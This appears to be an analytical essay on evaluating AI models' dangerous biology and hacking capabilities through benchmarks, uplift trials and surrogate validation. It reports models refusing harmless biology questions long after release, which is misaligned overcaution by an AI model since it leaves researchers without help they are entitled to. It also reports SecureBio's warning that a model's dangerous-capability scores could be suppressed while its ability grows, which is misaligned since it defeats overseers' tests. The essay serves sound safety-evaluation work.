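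Meta compared Code World Model with three other models whose weights anyone can download, and concluded that releasing it would add no serious risk to what was already available. This argument doesn't depend on the model lacking dangerous knowledge. One outcome Meta wants to prevent is the spread of "medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to low and moderate skill actors". Code World Model generally scored at or below the others on biology and cybersecurity questions. None of the four models took over any of ten practice machines, which is better evidence than their scores on the questions.

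### Comparing each model with the last

Independent testers also report how a new model compares with earlier ones. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in biology scores and no distinct jump. SecureBio got access to the model on October 26 and delivered its first findings four days later, faster than a laboratory trial could have.

Exam scores are more useful for comparing a new model with its predecessor than for setting a fixed pass mark. If the two models score about the same, and thorough tests found the predecessor safe enough, the developer has some reason to think the new model is too. A sudden jump in scores would be a reason to test the new model more thoroughly.

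But small increases add up. If five successive models each score three points higher than the one before, every increase could be within the margin of error even though the total rise is 15 points. Mowshowitz expects a sudden jump in biological capability at some point and doubts that Anthropic's method would catch it in advance. Meta's comparison has a similar weakness, because each powerful open model raises the baseline for judging the next one.

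Comparison can also fail because real ability may jump while exam scores stay level, as happened between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on isolated hacking tasks. An outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision asks Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with other organisations. The newest automated test the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026.

### The costs of the two errors

A developer can make two mistakes: releasing a dangerous model without enough safeguards, or restricting a harmless one. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, H is the cost of the first mistake and C is the cost of the second, restricting the model has the lower expected cost when:

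p > C / (C + H)

If H is 50 times C, the developer should restrict any model with more than about a 2% chance of being dangerous. In the original example, it should restrict flagged models, which have a 15% chance of being dangerous, and release the others, which have about a 1% chance. If H were only three times C, the cut-off would be 25% and the developer should release every model. If H were 100 times C, it should restrict them all.

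The exam score should change the developer's decision only if H is between about 6 and 72 times C. An exam that flags every model can't change the decision, whatever the ratio of H to C.

The case for acting on weak evidence is that the harm could be enormous. A pandemic might kill millions of people, while a needless restriction mostly causes delay and annoyance. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people make weapons. Some people may already be trying to misuse these models. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that the company blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development".

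Righetti also argues that good safeguards probably take teams of engineers months to build, so a developer that waits for a trial to prove the danger won't have them ready. Introducing safeguards early also gives the developer time to make them block fewer harmless questions.

The counterargument is that false alarms do real harm, largely to people doing useful work. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic deliberately launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because dangerous requests can look like ordinary research. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the company cut those blocks by about 85% in August 2026 while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

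Models can keep refusing harmless questions long after their release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks models' responses to 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. One Anthropic model answered only about 37% of the harmless prompts in October 2026 and about 57% in early November. Biologists who work on vaccines or diagnostic tests lose a useful tool when models refuse harmless questions.

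Precaution can also weaken the incentive to find out whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic says it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold if it already has the safeguards that threshold requires. This is a sensible use of a small team's time, but it leaves the public with less evidence about whether the safeguards were needed.

Developers can reduce the harm from a false alarm by restricting some users and not others. Anthropic releases each of its most capable models in two forms. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone. Mythos has looser safeguards, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites biomedical researchers to apply for it. When a false alarm does less harm, even weak evidence can justify safeguards, though it is a much poorer justification for blocking a whole field of science.

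Righetti accepts that a developer may release a model before a trial is complete if it can tighten the safeguards later and misuse is unlikely in the meantime. This reasoning doesn't apply to a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't take them back. Wrongly concluding that a model is safe therefore does the most harm when the model is open. Yet in assessing Code World Model, Meta assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, so it did not test what the model could do after someone had retrained it to cause harm.

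## Which evaluation designs have the stronger evidence

Developers need quick tests that predict the results of slow, realistic ones. A test's resemblance to the real task is a reason to hope it will do this, but isn't evidence that it does. In hiring, written knowledge tests predict job performance about as well as work samples do, although they look much less like the job. Most evaluations of dangerous capability somewhat resemble the real task, but few have direct evidence that their scores predict results on anything harder.

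| Design | Likeness to the real task | Direct evidence that scores predict a harder criterion | Reliability | Cost | How soon results go out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Low | Some for work on a computer, poor for what people do with a model | High with hundreds of questions | Up to $2.9 million to write, little to rerun | Often within months |
| Practical troubleshooting questions | Moderate | Very little | High overall, but small gaps mean little | About $0.4 million for VCT | Soon for ruling out danger, later for comparing models |
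| Open-ended research tasks | Moderate to high | Apparently none | Depends on the marking and the number of tasks | Many hours of experts' time | Not yet clear |
| Agentic evaluations | High in hacking, lower in biology | The best available, but mainly in hacking | Good if evaluators repeat the runs | Months to build, sometimes under $200 a run | Within months |
| Graded written plans | Covers planning only | Very little | Depends on the graders | Days of work for each participant | With each new model |
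| Uplift trials on written tasks | Includes the user but no laboratory work | Poor so far | Low with few participants | Dozens of people for hours or days | With each new model |
| Hands-on laboratory trials | The highest available in biology | Usually serve as the criterion | Low when few people succeed | $1.9 million for the largest | With each new model |

Agentic hacking tests have the strongest evidence because researchers have run the same models on easier and harder versions of the work. Irregular's multi-stage scenarios came closer than its isolated tasks to showing the jump in performance from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on a whole network, but this comparison covers only two models.

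In biology, novices did much better on written tasks when they had models from mid-2025, but models of the same generation gave novices no clear advantage in Active Site's laboratory trial. This comparison is the nearest thing to a direct check on whether written results predict laboratory ones, and a forecast based on the written result would have been far too high. The two trials used different tasks, so written trials may still predict laboratory results in other cases.

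### A hierarchy of evidence

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* sorts the evidence on biological risk into four tiers. From bottom to top, they are theoretical arguments, tests of a model on a computer, real-world uplift trials, and actual attacks and near-misses involving AI. The article compares the computer tests to experiments on cells in drug research, which are more informative than theory and cost much less than trials in patients.

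A study's tier doesn't determine how strong its evidence is. SecureBio considers a weekend trial with ten friends in a rented laboratory hardly better than an anecdote, so a good benchmark could easily be more informative. Even a real attack might be inconclusive, because investigators would have to work out whether the attackers would have succeeded without AI, and SecureBio expects the first attackers to be people who were already almost capable of carrying one out.

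SecureBio ranks uplift trials above the benchmarks it builds, even though it has an interest in how highly people rate those benchmarks. It also accepts that the link between benchmark scores and potential harm is poorly understood.

### Research tasks between exam and laboratory

Four benchmarks from 2026 resemble scientific work more closely than most exams do. One is *LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, which has 750 tasks written by 173 scientists with doctorates and industry experience. A model gets a request like one a scientist might send to a colleague, often with images, data or documents attached, and writes a single reply. OpenAI announced the benchmark in June (*Introducing LifeSciBench*, 2026).

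*GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) tests agents on 129 problems in genetics and related fields. The agent receives messy data and a quantity to estimate, but no instructions for analysing the data. A typical problem has six points where a plausible but wrong choice leads to a wrong answer.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench in November, a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw experimental data. According to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), OpenAI compiled the tasks from real experiments with Ligo, an enzyme design company, and the tasks include microscope images, plates of bacterial colonies and instrument readings. OpenAI argues that benchmarks built from published figures may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. This matters for novices, whose laboratory photographs are unlikely to look like those in a journal.

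Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) built *LabBench* at their company, Gamow Labs, from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics. An agent gets the records that the laboratory had at the time and is asked what to do next. The benchmark is unrelated to the older LAB-Bench.

The best models still fail most of these tasks. GPT-Rosalind, an OpenAI model specialised for the life sciences, scored highest on LifeSciBench. It earned 57.6% of the available points on average but passed only 36.1% of the tasks. Passing a task requires 70% of its points. As with written attack plans, partial credit can hide failures. On 109 tasks, the model earned at least half the points on average but passed less than a fifth of the time.

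GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of the text-only tasks but only 28.1% of those with files or web links. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the files and links may not explain the whole gap.

GPT-5.6 Sol Pro had the best result on GeneBench-Pro, at 31.5%. The standard GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28.7% of the time at its highest reasoning setting but only 3.7% with reasoning turned off. An evaluator who tested it only with reasoning off would have badly underestimated its capability.

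#### Marking open-ended work

Scientists can often analyse the same data in several reasonable ways, which makes it hard to mark an answer as wrong. Suppose a task has six decisions, and at each one a scientist has a 10% chance of making a sound choice that the marking key doesn't allow. Only 0.9^6, or 53%, of sound analyses would then pass, and the benchmark would look harder than it is.

Li and Ho tried to avoid this by simulating all the data, so they could check that plausible mistakes led to clearly different answers. Outside experts reviewed 84 of the problems and still found faults. In one case the answer key came from an incorrect version of a standard method, so correct answers might have been marked wrong. The researchers withdrew two problems and revised others, but 47 of the final 129 had no outside review.

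Another solution is to judge a method by how well it works. Turner describes EUREKA-Bench, an OpenAI test in which a model develops new methods for prediction tasks in computational biology. OpenAI scores how accurately each method predicts held-out results, so any sound approach can do well.

LabBench is more exposed to the problem because it marks agents against what the laboratory decided. Biologists checked every task, but the laboratory may sometimes have had other good options. Of the 406 marking criteria, 182 were not met by any agent, and some of those could be arbitrary rather than difficult.

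#### Interpreting results and choosing experiments

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 led LabBench, each meeting about 41% of the criteria. The 95% intervals are wide (34% to 48% for GPT-6 Astra) because there were only 20 tasks. The five agents were much better at understanding past experiments than at planning new ones. They met 47% of the criteria for identifying what something was, but only 21% of those for choosing, ranking or committing to an option. None met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

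Reilly and colleagues then took five central decisions that every agent had got wrong and gave GPT-6 Astra a one-sentence hint for each, and it got all five right. In one task, four of the five agents had designed the right experiment but ranked it second. The hint was to rank first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a bystander.

The researchers conclude that the model already had the knowledge but didn't reliably use it. This is plausible, since the hints contained no new biology. But a hint like that one also supplies the scientific judgement the task was meant to test. GPT-6 Astra tried each task once with a hint. Repeating the tasks without hints would show how often it changes its answer anyway.

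If the finding holds, these models would help experts, who can supply the missing judgement themselves, more than novices. The models' lack of judgement would also matter more for developing a new weapon than for copying a known one, because someone following published work has fewer experiments to choose.

#### Realism is still the main evidence

Liu and colleagues asked 453 independent experts to review LifeSciBench, and 98.3% agreed that its tasks reflected realistic work. This is good evidence that the tasks resemble what scientists do. They acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't measure a model's effect on live research, and suggest that future work compare scores with results from real laboratories. None of the four benchmarks was designed to measure weapons work, so a developer using them to judge that risk would need a further argument that the scores are relevant to it.

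### Uplift trials as a criterion

Researchers could check these benchmarks against uplift trials, but this is useful only if the trials' own results are sound. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such trials. The interviews covered 16 studies, six of them on biology, with a median of 110 participants. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the findings may not reflect how developers run their own trials.

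The model can change during the trial. An interviewee working on a cybersecurity study noticed that a public model had started refusing many more requests since the team began planning. If an update reaches only some participants, people in the same group will be using different versions. The comparison with the control group can still be fair if everyone gets the update at once, but the result will then combine the effects of more than one version. Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers access to fixed versions of their models.

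People in the control group may also use AI, since anyone with an internet connection can open a chatbot, and this makes the model's effect look smaller than it is. Suppose a model raises the success rate from 20% to 40%, and a quarter of the control group secretly uses it. The control group's success rate rises to 25%, and the measured gain falls from 20 percentage points to 15. Researchers can supply restricted laptops or offer amnesty to participants who admit cheating. Rewards for success make participants try as hard as a determined attacker might, but they also make cheating more tempting.

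Like Righetti, one interviewee thought that inexperience can hide a model's usefulness, and said that a complete novice might succeed after six months of practice. Another complained that people confuse how well users can apply a model now with how well they will apply it a few years after its release. A trial measures the first, but a decision to publish a model's weights depends heavily on the second.

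A trial also covers only one route to harm and one type of person. A model that showed no uplift on the tested route might still help with another. Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals with different motives. SecureBio adds that a positive result with novices might not persuade an official who worries mainly about people with some training.

For commercial or security reasons, three of the 16 studies were unlikely to be published, so the public evidence is probably incomplete too. One interviewee said that when developers report trials, readers often can't tell whether participants had a day or a week.

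These problems affect positive and negative results differently. A reader of SecureBio's article noted in a comment that if one model helps people, its more capable successor presumably will too. A finding of no uplift can become outdated with the next model, which may be good enough to help. A positive result could also become outdated if the developer adds safeguards that block the dangerous help.

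Paskov and colleagues recommend basing policy on several studies with different designs. An evaluator who wants to validate a benchmark needs several trials anyway.

### Benchmark results that track uplift

SecureBio proposes looking for "correlates of uplift", benchmark results that rise and fall with how much a model helps people in practice. The name comes from vaccine research, where scientists use easily measured immune responses, such as antibody levels, to estimate whether a vaccine will protect people.

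Researchers would start with a laboratory trial and save the participants' conversations with the models. They would find the points where good advice helped or bad advice caused a failure, and then write or choose benchmark tasks that test the advice models give at those points. If one model helps people avoid a common mistake and another doesn't, the benchmark should show the same difference. Evaluators could then run the benchmark on each new model, which SecureBio estimates would cost about a tenth as much as a trial.

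Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis of the cloning task is a first step. They studied the choice of materials for three reasons: later success depended on it, a model with enough information should have got it right, and participants' notebooks recorded what they chose. It would take a new trial to show whether the better advice they found in 2026 models leads to more successes.

#### How a plausible surrogate misled doctors

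Medicine has long used surrogate measures, which are cheap measurements used in place of outcomes that are slow or expensive to observe. In the 1980s, many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress extra heartbeats in patients who had survived a heart attack. Patients with more extra beats were more likely to die, and the drugs reduced the beats, so doctors had good reason to expect the drugs to save lives.

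The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this expectation in 1,498 patients whose extra heartbeats, the surrogate, had decreased on encainide or flecainide. It randomly assigned them to continue the drug or take a placebo. After an average of ten months, the death rate was more than twice as high on the drugs (63 of 755 patients) as on the placebo (26 of 743).

#### Prentice's conditions

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate needs in order to replace the true outcome in a trial. In the form that researchers usually use, there are four conditions:

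1. The treatment affects the surrogate.
2. The treatment affects the true outcome.
3. The surrogate is associated with the true outcome.
4. Among patients with the same value of the surrogate, the treatment makes no further difference to the true outcome.

The last condition is the most demanding. In symbols:

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Here T is the true outcome, S is the surrogate and Z is the treatment. The heart drugs failed this condition because they could provoke fatal heart rhythms, a danger that a patient's count of extra beats didn't capture.

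For a benchmark, the treatment is the model a person uses, the surrogate is that model's score, and the true outcome is whether the person succeeds in the laboratory. The fourth condition then requires people to succeed equally often with any two models that have the same score. Suppose two models both score 50% on a virology exam, but one asks about missing details and the other replies with pages of confident text. If people succeed more often with the first model, the exam is not a complete surrogate.

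Unlike patients, who each have their own heartbeat count, people who use the same model all share one benchmark score. A trial that compares one model with the internet therefore can't test the fourth condition. To test it, researchers need many models, including some with similar scores that differ in other ways.

A benchmark that passes this test could still fail if developers start training models to do well or badly on it. SecureBio warns that a company could hold down its model's score on a dangerous-capability test while the underlying ability keeps growing. Such training would change the surrogate without improving the outcome that matters, as the heart drugs did. Keeping the questions secret helps, but researchers would also have to repeat the validation periodically.

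### A study to validate a benchmark

A validation study needs enough models to estimate a correlation and enough people per model to measure each success rate. Suppose the true correlation between benchmark scores and success rates is 0.8, the average success rate is 40%, and the true rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across models. If N people use each model, the reliability of the measured success rates is:

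0.10² / (0.10² + 0.4 × 0.6 / N)

The reliability is 0.51 with 25 people per model and 0.76 with 75. The table uses the methods described earlier for unreliable measurements and small samples, on the assumption that error in the benchmark scores is negligible.

| Models | People per model | People using models | Expected observed r | 95% interval around that r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 250 | 0.57 | −0.09 to 0.88 |
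| 10 | 75 | 750 | 0.70 | 0.12 to 0.92 |
| 30 | 25 | 750 | 0.57 | 0.27 to 0.77 |
| 30 | 75 | 2,250 | 0.70 | 0.45 to 0.84 |

A study with 750 participants gives a more precise answer if it divides them among 30 models rather than ten. Each measured success rate is less reliable with fewer people per model, but the study can compare three times as many models.

Researchers could spread the 30 models over five trials. Each trial would have 200 participants, with 25 using each of six models and 50 using only the internet. Active Site's trial was only moderately smaller, with 153. If a new trial started every six months, the fifth would begin two years after the first.

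Each trial should include strong and weak models of about the same age. Otherwise, the benchmark might seem to predict success only because newer models are better at everything. Researchers should also check whether the benchmark predicts success better than a model's release date or general capability score does. If a virology test adds no predictive value beyond those, evaluators could skip it.

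The tasks must be neither too hard nor too easy. In Active Site's trial, only about 5% of participants with access to models completed all three core tasks. If the average success rate were 5% and the models' true rates had a standard deviation of three percentage points, the expected correlation with 25 people per model would fall to 0.45. A shorter task, such as cell culture, would distinguish models better but resemble the whole dangerous task less. Researchers could include both, though the evidence from the longer task would be weaker.

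Before each trial, the team should publish the success rate that the benchmark predicts for every model. The last trial would be the fairest test, because the researchers would have fixed the relationship between scores and success using the first four. Even a good result would validate the benchmark only for similar people and tasks. Nobody can check whether the results apply to real attacks, so researchers have to rely on judgement, as the forecasters did when Parry and colleagues asked them about outbreaks.

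### Costs and regular trials

SecureBio estimates that developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a large uplift trial costs millions. Luca Righetti's figures in the METR commentary show a smaller difference, since Active Site's $1.9 million trial cost more than VCT but less than LAB-Bench. Benchmarks save the most money after they are developed, because evaluators can rerun them on new models without recruiting anyone.

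At Active Site's average of about $12,400 per participant, the five-trial study would cost about $12 million. It could cost less, since according to Righetti most of a trial's costs are fixed and adding another model is straightforward. But each extra model in this design needs its own group of users, which would limit the saving.

Righetti considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, especially people good at running operations. The trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work, including designing the tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting participants. Romero-Severson and colleagues also found that such studies are hard to carry out well and can take months to plan and run. A permanent team could reuse its laboratory, tasks and methods. Righetti suggests that AI companies could pool money for the work or that government institutes could run it.

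Righetti proposes in-depth trials about every six months, each testing several models, to check the benchmarks that developers use in between. If decision-makers needed constant evidence, a trial could run continuously and recruit new people as new models appeared. SecureBio expects researchers to manage perhaps one trial a year, so developers would have to rely on each check for longer.

Suppose that in a January trial, 20% of people succeed with a model that scores 50 on a benchmark, and 35% succeed with one that scores 60. In March, a developer has a new model that scores 70. A straight line through the January results predicts a success rate of 50%, so the developer adds strong safeguards. If only 30% of people succeed with the new model in a July trial, researchers correct the line and the developer can relax some of the safeguards.

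An exam score can also understate the danger. If the March model scored 60 and the July trial found that 60% of people succeeded with it instead of 35%, the developer would have run it for months with weak safeguards. It couldn't tighten those safeguards if it had published the weights.
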